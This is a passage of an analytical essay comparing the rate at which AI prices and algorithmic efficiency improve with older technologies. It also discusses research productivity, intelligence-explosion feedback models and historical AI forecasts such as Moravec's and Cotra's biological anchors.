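| Epoch AI essay, author's guess | 10x | 2–50x |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Scher measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a capability can be much easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance for about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model it depended on. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way in order to measure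 progress at the frontier, so their 6x is a better guide to how quickly the computation needed to develop new capabilities falls.

Direct comparisons between models can also give absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold reduction would be an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times. Statistical models smooth out such outliers, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. The 2024 study, for instance, assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time.

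The efficiency gain may also depend on how much computation a developer uses. In experiments that the Epoch AI essay describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at a very small scale. With 30 times as much computation, it was 26 times as efficient as the older network. Extrapolating to recent large training runs gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, but those runs are about 100,000 times larger than the biggest experiments.

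If that pattern holds, a few old inventions could look like continual algorithmic progress simply because developers keep training larger models. The calculation that multiplies 4x by 6x to get 24x a year would then be wrong to treat growth in computation and in algorithmic efficiency as independent, because slower growth in the first would also slow the second. The essay also suggests that better training data explains much of the measured progress, and gains from data might continue even if training runs stopped growing.

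All these estimates largely miss improvements in the later stages of training, because developers publish little about how much computation those stages use. One study cited in the essay found that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the computation to reach a given score on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That gain came from a single change in method, so it can't simply be added to an annual rate.

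## Is AI improving faster than earlier technologies did?

On 28 September 2026, Epoch AI claimed that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology, based on a comparison with four older technologies. The table shows the annual factors from that comparison, as reported by Pplware, and the rate from Zhu's index of AI prices. The total falls come from compounding each rate over its period.

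| | Period | Annual factor | Log rate | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 0.05 | 50-fold |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 0.15 | 130-fold |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 0.41 | 80 billion-fold |
| AI, average listed model (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.67x | 0.51 | 2-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 0.61 | 2 million-fold |
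| AI, cheapest model that reaches a score (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 13x | 2.56 | 2,000-fold |

By these log rates, AI is improving about four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity.

By Epoch AI's measure, AI has become cheaper by a larger factor in three years than batteries did in 33 years or household electricity did in 81. Computing and DNA sequencing have still become cheaper by far larger factors in total, but at slower rates over decades.

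A separate estimate supports the figure for DNA sequencing. El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis (2026), in *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems*, fitted an exponential curve to past prices and found that sequencing, which reads DNA, became 47.9% cheaper each year, so a dollar bought 1.92x as much. Synthesis, which writes DNA, became only 16.7% cheaper each year, or 1.20x as much per dollar. AI's log rate of improvement is about four times that of sequencing and 14 times that of synthesis, so even within one technology, the comparison depends a lot on which service is used.

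According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, almost exactly the historical rate for computing. It improved little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 1.49x annual growth accounts for about 0.40 of AI's log rate of 2.56. The other 2.16 must come from more efficient models, shrinking profit margins or flaws in the measurement.

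### The cheapest model and the average one

Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison mixes different kinds of price. The older series follow market prices of fairly uniform products, while the AI series covers a variety of services that keep changing and follows only the price of the cheapest adequate model.

Zhu's index averages the prices of all listed models, and on that measure AI has improved slightly faster than computing and slightly more slowly than DNA sequencing. But Zhu's central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the method, so AI could have improved more slowly than computing or faster than sequencing.

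The hedonic indices for older computer products are the closest match in method. They fell at log rates of 0.54 for microprocessors in 2009–13 and 0.36 for personal computers in 1989–92. If Zhu's 0.51 is right, the average AI service has been getting cheaper about as fast as microprocessors did, which is quick but not remarkable.

But in Zhu's small sample with usage data, weighting models by use gave a log rate of 3.07, higher than Epoch AI's 2.56. So following the cheapest model does bias the comparison in AI's favour, but that bias could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the gap. Zhu also warns against using the main estimate to forecast later months.

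The comparison with the slower technologies is more reliable. Zhu's lowest central estimate is more than twice the rate for batteries and about seven times the rate for electricity, although its 95% interval includes zero.

### Prices and costs

Shrinking margins may explain part of the fall in AI prices, and competition is putting pressure on margins. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks.

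Changes in margins affect every price series, but they distort short ones much more. A change that cut a price fourfold would add 0.02 to the annual log rate over the 81 years of the electricity series, 0.06 over the 24 years of DNA sequencing, and 0.46 over AI's three years. Subtracting 0.46 from Epoch AI's figure would still leave a rate 3.4 times that of DNA sequencing.

Growing discounts from list prices would bias the comparison the other way. Even the list price can be ambiguous. Zhu found one model with three kinds of price at release: its developer's discounted launch price, a different price listed on a comparison site for the developer's own service, and resellers' prices.

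Estimates of improvement in the technology itself are less affected by price wars than list prices are. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, which is rough, and Zheng and colleagues' estimate for chips combine to 4.3x a year. That is a log rate of 1.46, or 2.4 times the rate for DNA sequencing and 3.5 times the rate for computing.

### Test scores and physical units

The comparison with electricity is biased in AI's favour, because benchmark tuning can make a cheap AI model look as useful as an older one when it is not, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do the same work in 1973 as in 1892.

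Epoch AI's results show some evidence of the problem. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the tests include random elements, which make them harder to train for, and that prices fell more slowly on those tests than on the others. But even the slowest price decline for any of the games was 7x a year, a log rate of about 2, more than three times the rate for DNA sequencing.

High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. The test measured how good the models are, not how fast the cost of useful work is falling, but the results do mean that the 13x shouldn't be read as the rate at which an employee's work is getting cheaper.

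Still, tuning would need to have an enormous effect to explain all of AI's lead over DNA sequencing. At sequencing's average rate, a price falls about sixfold in three years, whereas the price in Epoch AI's data fell about 2,000-fold. For tuning to account for the difference, an answer from today's cheap model would have to be worth only about 1/330 as much as one from the older model with the same score.

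There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because the threshold price ignores any performance above the threshold.

### AI prices before 2023

The measured price of AI has fallen about 2,000-fold since 2023. Epoch AI's chart shows a much larger fall, by a factor of hundreds of thousands in about five years, but most of the difference is extrapolated.

This makes the chart more dramatic but does not affect the 13x rate, which Epoch AI calculated from the later data. The extrapolation also seems reasonable given the few older prices. In Epoch AI's earlier dataset, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $20 in September 2022 and $2 in March 2023. That is a 30-fold fall in under 16 months, or about 14x a year.

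The venture capital firm a16z found a similar trend over a longer period. The price of GPT-3-level performance fell 1,000-fold in three years, or tenfold a year. The firm warns that developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident.

These estimates use the price per token, which was a better guide to the cost of an answer before reasoning models. But the evidence from that period depends heavily on one company's decisions. The first drop, from $60 to $20, was a price cut on the same model, GPT-3, so it could reflect a lower margin as easily as a lower cost.

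### Three years against decades

Tom's Hardware objects that the older series end too early, since the computing data stop in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. Extending them would probably increase AI's lead. Adding Coyle and Hampton's estimates for ordinary processors up to 2022 lowers the long-run rate for computing from 1.51x to about 1.43x a year, which would make AI seven times as fast instead of six. The rate for electricity would probably fall too, because American electricity became more expensive for about a decade after 1973.

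AI's short record is a bigger concern. Roodman and Emberson warn that their figures are not exact, because they have three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them. Progress in those three years could also have been unusually fast for a technology whose long-run rate of improvement is much lower.

Farmer and Lafond's model can be used to estimate how likely that would be if AI's true long-run rate were 0.61, the same as for DNA sequencing. If AI's yearly changes also varied as much as those in their sequencing data, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and shocks carried over from year to year as much as in their model, the three-year average would have a standard deviation of about 0.6.

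AI's measured rate of 2.56 is then more than three standard deviations above the long-run rate, so luck is a poor explanation. But the rate of 1.46 for chips and algorithms is only 1.4 standard deviations above it, which is not unusual, especially since people are making this comparison because AI has recently improved so fast.

AI's long-run average rate of improvement could still fall to that of DNA sequencing, but only if progress slowed severely. After three years of falling 13x a year, the price of AI would have to fall by only 1.4x a year for the next 21 years to match sequencing's 24-year average. Chips alone are currently improving a little faster than that.

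### Young and mature technologies

Technologies may improve fastest when they are new, because the easy improvements are still available. If so, comparing AI's first few years with another technology's whole history exaggerates how fast AI is improving relative to the older technology.

One way to compare technologies is to look at them at the same age. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a presentation by an investment firm, plots the prices of electricity, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT response by the number of years since "Year 0". But Year 0 is the first year with data, which may be long after the technology first appeared. The chart also shows each price as a percentage of its starting level, so a fall of 99% looks almost the same as a fall of 99.99%, even though the second leaves the price a hundred times lower.

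The older technologies did not consistently improve faster or slower as they aged. DNA sequencing improved much faster before 2013 than after, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, computing improved fastest in the decade 1985–95, some forty years after the first electronic computers.

How fast AI prices fall depends on how long ago models first reached a given score, as well as on the age of the technology. Roodman and Emberson found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, a log rate of 1.54. This slower rate is still 2.5 times the log rate for DNA sequencing, so AI's lead does not depend entirely on scores that models have only just reached.

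However, the sequencing series follows the price of the same service for 24 years, and no AI score has a record nearly that long. Nobody knows whether the log rate will shrink by the same proportion over the following two years, but if it did, it would drop to 0.55, slightly below the average for DNA sequencing.

### The best three years of older technologies

It would be fairer to compare AI's three years with the fastest three years of each older technology. Averages set an upper limit on the rate of improvement in those years, though they don't give the exact rate.

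Battery prices fell about 130-fold between 1991 and 2024. If the entire fall had happened within three years, prices would have fallen by a factor of about 5 per year (the cube root of 130). The actual fastest three years must have been slower, unless prices rose substantially at other times.

For DNA sequencing, this method gives a limit too high to be useful, but the volatility of the series gives a tighter one. According to Our World in Data (2025), Farmer and Lafond used one month's cost per human-sized genome for each year and adjusted it for inflation. Their log rate averaged 0.84 over about twelve yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.83.

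If the best three changes averaged x above the mean of 0.84, the other nine averaged x/3 below it. The squared deviations then add up to at least 3x² + 9(x/3)², or 4x². Since the standard deviation is 0.83, they add up to 11 × 0.83², or 7.6. So x is at most 1.38, and the best three years averaged at most 2.22, or about ninefold a year.

| | Average annual factor | Upper limit for the best three years |
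|---|---|---|
| US household electricity, 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 4x |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 5x |
| Computing, 1945–55 | 1.57x | 4.5x |
| Computing, 1985–95 | 2.10x | 12x |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–13 | 2.32x | 9x |

The limits for computing are rougher than the others because they come from Nordhaus's decade averages. Those averages smooth over differences between individual machines, and the fastest three years could have spanned two decades. A threefold disagreement about one early machine can alone change an annual improvement factor measured over three years by 1.4x.

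AI's 13x is above every limit in the table. Computing comes closest, but it could have reached 12x a year only if all its progress from 1985 to 1995 had happened in three of those years.

The 4.3x estimate for chips and algorithms is much less exceptional. Computing would have matched it if about 60% of its log-scale progress between 1985 and 1995 had come in three of those years. DNA sequencing would have needed three years at 0.62 above its average log rate, which is less than one standard deviation of its yearly changes. Sequencing therefore probably had three years as good as AI's by this measure, and computing may have too.

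### Is AI's pace unprecedented?

The best argument that AI is improving at an unprecedented rate is that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen so fast that no single correction removes AI's lead over earlier technologies. Even after hypothetical allowances for both shrinking profit margins and benchmark tuning, the price falls by a factor of 4.7 a year, which is faster than the average for any of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study. AI also benefits from the same chip improvements as the rest of computing, and better algorithms add further gains.

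The best argument that AI is not improving faster is that the 13x figure combines a favourable measure with a favourable period. The average listed model has become cheaper at about the same rate as computing or DNA sequencing, and Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. If the effect of shrinking margins is excluded, DNA sequencing probably improved as quickly in its best years as AI has. Sequencing then slowed, and AI has not existed in its current form long enough to show whether it will do the same.

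On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Epoch AI's. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has very probably fallen faster than the price of electricity, batteries, computing or DNA sequencing fell in any three-year span of the periods compared. It is much less clear that the underlying technology has improved at an unprecedented rate, and the evidence does not show that the average price of AI services has fallen unusually fast.

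Epoch AI's claim about "any other transformative technology" also goes beyond its four comparisons, none of which involves software. A better algorithm can make an AI service cheaper as soon as the developer adopts it, whereas a better battery requires new production lines. Older software that solves a fixed problem, such as planning delivery routes, would be a fairer comparison for the algorithmic part of AI's progress.

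## How much of the improvement is bought with growing research effort and spending?

A technology can improve at a constant rate for decades even though each year's improvement takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe this with a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If a technology keeps improving by 35% a year while the number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much growth as before. A forecaster who extends that rate into the future therefore also assumes that research effort will keep growing.

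### Falling research productivity

Bloom and colleagues usually measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could hire. For diseases, they count scientific publications instead.

| | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23x | 41x |
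| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18x | 18x |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23x | 52x |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5x | 12x |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9x | 5x |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16x | 23x |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5x | 1.2x |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, a log rate of 0.35 per year, so all of the fall in chip research productivity comes from rising effort. The final version of the paper (Bloom et al., 2020, *American Economic Review*) also puts the rise in effort at more than 18-fold. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold, and slower growth in total factor productivity explains less than a factor of two of that fall. Relihan's article for MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' estimate that the United States must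 double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth in GDP per person constant.

Productivity did not fall everywhere. In cotton, it rose by about 1.3% a year if research on crop protection is included.

### Objections to the measure

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under different ways of adding up the industry's spending. Intel's spending alone would imply a fall of about 350-fold, but that is a poor measure of the whole industry because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

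Average graduate earnings may also be a poor guide to researchers' pay. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, pay for equally able researchers rose faster than the average, and research effort grew more slowly than the table shows. Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019) repeats the calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. Research productivity for chips then falls by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%.

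Research has become less productive even for single products such as corn. This counts against some economists' earlier argument that the decline appears only in aggregate. They reasoned that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product, and what each achieves, might not change.

Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers produced only 41% more ideas, research productivity for chips would still have fallen, but about fourfold rather than 18-fold.

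Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to how an idea is defined. It counts 25 doublings in the number of transistors since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did. It argues that needing many more researchers to do this is unsurprising. A short follow-up, *Should-Read*, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

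Bloom and colleagues largely concede the objection to their wording, and say a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is still the right one for forecasting, because a long-run baseline is a constant percentage rate. The evidence is that sustaining such a rate has usually required ever more research.

### What goes into AI progress

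AI's inputs have grown far faster than those of the chip industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew 2–3x a year between 2023 and 2025, the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3x a year, and the computation used in training runs has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. Research effort on chips took about ten years to double, while AI companies have doubled theirs in a year or less.

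Some of the progress comes from higher spending. *From AGI to ASI* splits the growth of effective computation into three factors: 2.5x a year from higher spending on hardware, 1.5x from better hardware per dollar, and 3x from more efficient algorithms. Together they give about 11x a year. On a log scale, spending accounts for 38% of the growth, hardware for 17% and algorithms for 45%. If spending stopped growing, effective computation would still grow 4.5x a year.

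That remainder also costs money, because better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

### Moore's law or researchers?

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, ask how much of AI's long-run progress comes from Moore's law and how much from people. They use a standard economic formula:

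output = A × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Here A is a productivity term. The exponents come from American industry accounts, in which research organisations spend about 80% of their value added on pay. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, research output doubles every ten. AI papers and patents have grown at that rate for several decades, so the formula explains why computing power grew about five times as fast as research output.

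It does less well on benchmark measures of what AI can do. These measures, including an index built from 8,858 task-dataset combinations, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for example, equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

The exponent of 0.2 on computing may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models. If the exponent were two thirds, output would double every three years, which is close to the benchmark figures. The match could be a coincidence, since a doubling of a benchmark index has no fixed meaning, but it suggests that computing matters more to AI research now than it did over the whole period.

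### The returns parameter

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls by two thirds a year. For chips, it fell by about 7% a year. This comparison is unfair to AI because the measure falls quickly whenever effort rises quickly.

The returns parameter, r, accounts for growth in research effort. It is the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. When both grow steadily, r is the log rate of improvement divided by the log rate of growth in effort. For chips it is 0.35/0.068, or about 5. The values below for other fields are the inverse of a measure of diminishing returns in Bloom and colleagues' appendix, and the value for AI comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

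| | r |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 |
| AI algorithmic efficiency | 1 |
| US agriculture | 0.6 |
| US economy | 0.4 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 0.16 |

These values of r show how much each field's progress depends on growing research effort. They don't rank the fields by how easy they are, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip is a much smaller achievement than doubling the productivity of an economy. If chip research had stayed at its 2014 level, an r of 5 implies that transistor counts would still have risen 13-fold over the next ten years, compared with about 33-fold on trend. If AI research stopped growing now, an r of 1 implies that efficiency would improve 2.1x in the first year, 1.5x in the second and 1.3x in the third. After ten years the total gain would be 12-fold, instead of 59,000-fold at 3x a year.

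AI's recent rate of improvement is therefore an unreliable baseline for forecasting. Staff and spending can't triple every year for long, and unless something else makes up for their slower growth, the rate of improvement should drop quickly.

### When AI does the research

AI could supply the growing research effort. If AI models did all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of their software would let those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would speed up only if this workforce grew faster than the research got harder.

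With an r of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long. With an r of 2, each doubling requires 1.4 times as much research, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.7 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

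| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 512 years | 5 years | 20 months |

Chip improvement had an r of 5 without such an explosion, because doubling the transistors on a chip did not add as much research effort as doubling the number of engineers.

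With an r of 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round includes a training run of at least a few weeks, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite.

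Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that r is probably above 1. It cites estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, and that the cost of running one halves about every four. The training estimate leaves out improvements made after initial training, and the running-cost estimate includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Forethought uses a halving time of six months, which is a 4x efficiency gain per year. It judges that research effort has probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

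The next table shows the r that different combinations of growth rates imply.

| Efficiency gain a year | Effort grows 2x a year | Effort grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4x (Forethought) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Epoch AI notes that some published estimates of r are below 1 and others are above it, and that some assume a 3x efficiency gain, well below the 10x guessed in its essay. The right-hand column is probably better because research effort includes chips for experiments as well as staff. Even so, estimates of the efficiency gain vary so widely that r could be well below 1 or above 2.

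### Experiments need chips

If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold, the number of chips available for their experiments would not grow as much. It is hard to tell from past data how much this matters, because AI companies increased their staff and their computing power at the same time. One attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

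Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This argument holds if findings from small experiments reliably apply to large models.

They may not be, because some innovations, such as the transformer, seem to save more computation in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration, with A for the quality of algorithms and T for training computation:

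capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A reaches T, further improvements to algorithms have no effect until someone builds more chips. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but if it is even partly like this, a value of r estimated from years when computing grew rapidly would overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. If the human total grows by 4% a year, the AI total would multiply by about 21 each year. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it rivals the human contribution, total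 research effort grows at nearly AI's rate.

In Bloom and colleagues' framework, a century of research adds up to about 2,700 times this year's effort if effort grows by 5% a year. To fit that into a decade, effort would have to grow about 2.1x a year from today's level, or about 3x a year if doubling the number of researchers produced only 41% more ideas. Both rates are far below 21x, so the argument holds even with sharply falling research productivity and a large slowdown in AI.

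MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is weaker on whether AI can substitute for everything else research requires. They expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics, and more in fields like mathematics and computer science. Yet much of the last century's progress, from penicillin to high-yield crops, depended on physical trials. A century of progress within a decade is therefore much more plausible in some fields than overall.

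### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues test a different claim, that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They conclude that AI's feedback on its own progress is not yet strong enough for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't strictly need feedback that strong, since chips and investment could keep growing, but stronger feedback would make their timetable more likely.

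A rise of one log point, or 2.7x, in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. With an r of 1, research effort must then rise by a full log point to produce another gain of the same size. For the loop to sustain itself, each index point therefore has to add 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

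But the threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves 10x a year rather than 3x, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the paper's estimate. If AI has only doubled productivity, the estimate drops to 4%, below both thresholds. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate the current effect.

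Even if the feedback passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total computation would never fall by more than half.

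## How have forecasters used historical rates to predict AI, and with what results?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by extrapolating the price of computing. Others have extrapolated trends in AI itself or in world economic growth, and some expect AI to change the economy as slowly as earlier technologies did.

### Buying a brain's worth of computing

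Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated how much computing a human brain does by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

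He then projected when a computer that powerful would become affordable. The table shows how his forecasts changed, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Time of forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Linked chips, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
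| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The date slipped partly because he raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold and partly because nobody funded a huge project. His price projections held up well. Grace (2015) found that computing prices were fairly consistent with his 1997 graph. A chip capable of 100 trillion calculations a second cost about $1,600 in 2024, or less than $1,000 in 1998 money, according to Zheng and colleagues' figures. That price excludes the rest of the computer, and the speed is for low-precision calculations, but the hardware seems to have arrived on time or a little early.

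However, affordable hardware doesn't guarantee human-level AI. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that human-level AI still required theoretical breakthroughs. Forecasters can't predict when those will come by projecting computing prices.

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second and used Moore's law to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. His estimate is 100 times Moravec's. At the average rate of improvement since 1945, computing takes about ten years to become 100 times cheaper, so this difference alone moves the predicted date by about a decade.

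Kurzweil also addressed the objection that exponential trends level off, arguing that each technology follows an S-curve but a new one takes over and keeps the overall trend going. The move from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors fits this account, but processor improvement slowed after 2005, which shows that the next technology doesn't always arrive in time to keep up the pace.

### Biological anchors

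Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Training takes far more computation than running a finished model, so she could not estimate it from the brain's speed alone. She used six comparisons with biology to estimate how many calculations training would take with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's visual summary gives the following median and weight for each comparison.

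| Anchor | Median calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All brain activity over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

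The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped, and it ranges from seconds to years. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For each year, she compared the computation a developer could afford with the amount needed to train transformative AI. This gave an 8% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050, and a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

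Cotra's projected growth rates were too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, compares them with Epoch AI's later data. Effective computation grew 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3x. On a log scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective computation.

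She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but not for general ability. She also said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 calculations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times higher. Starting in 2020, effective computation would cover that gap by 2041 if it grew 3.6x a year and by 2031 if it grew 10.7x a year. The faster rate is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

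Tom Davidson's 2023 model added feedback from AI that helps with research, and predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's, which moved the date to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI models of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved it to late 2028. Crox says the 2.5% is hard to support with data, so about half of the total revision depends on a guess. His full set of scenarios, which allows for slower growth in spending, gives a mean date of 2030.

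Critics think the method itself is flawed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to how AI develops. The evolution anchor, for example, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Training computation may also be the wrong thing to track. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer.

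Astral Codex Ten answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the median. This is a reasonable defence of the median but not of the range. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, partly because it used fixed values for future rates of improvement instead of treating them as uncertain.

In 2023 Epoch AI replaced the biological comparisons with evidence from language models. Its researchers estimated how much computation a model would need before human judges had great difficulty telling its scientific writing from an expert's. The median date for such a model was 2029, which is 23 years earlier than Cotra's median. The 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084, which is so wide that events in the next few years can hardly disprove the forecast.

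### Extending AI's own trends

In 2025 METR projected that AI models would be able to complete many month-long software tasks within five years if time horizons kept doubling every seven months. Progress so far has been faster than that. GPT-5 had a time horizon of three hours in August 2025, which would have grown to about 5.5 hours by February 2026 on that trend. Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, although the estimate's wide margin of error just includes 5.5.

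Cotra made a new set of forecasts in January 2026, and by early March she thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. She later concluded that AI had also beaten her forecast about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, but that case was more ambiguous on a closer look, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

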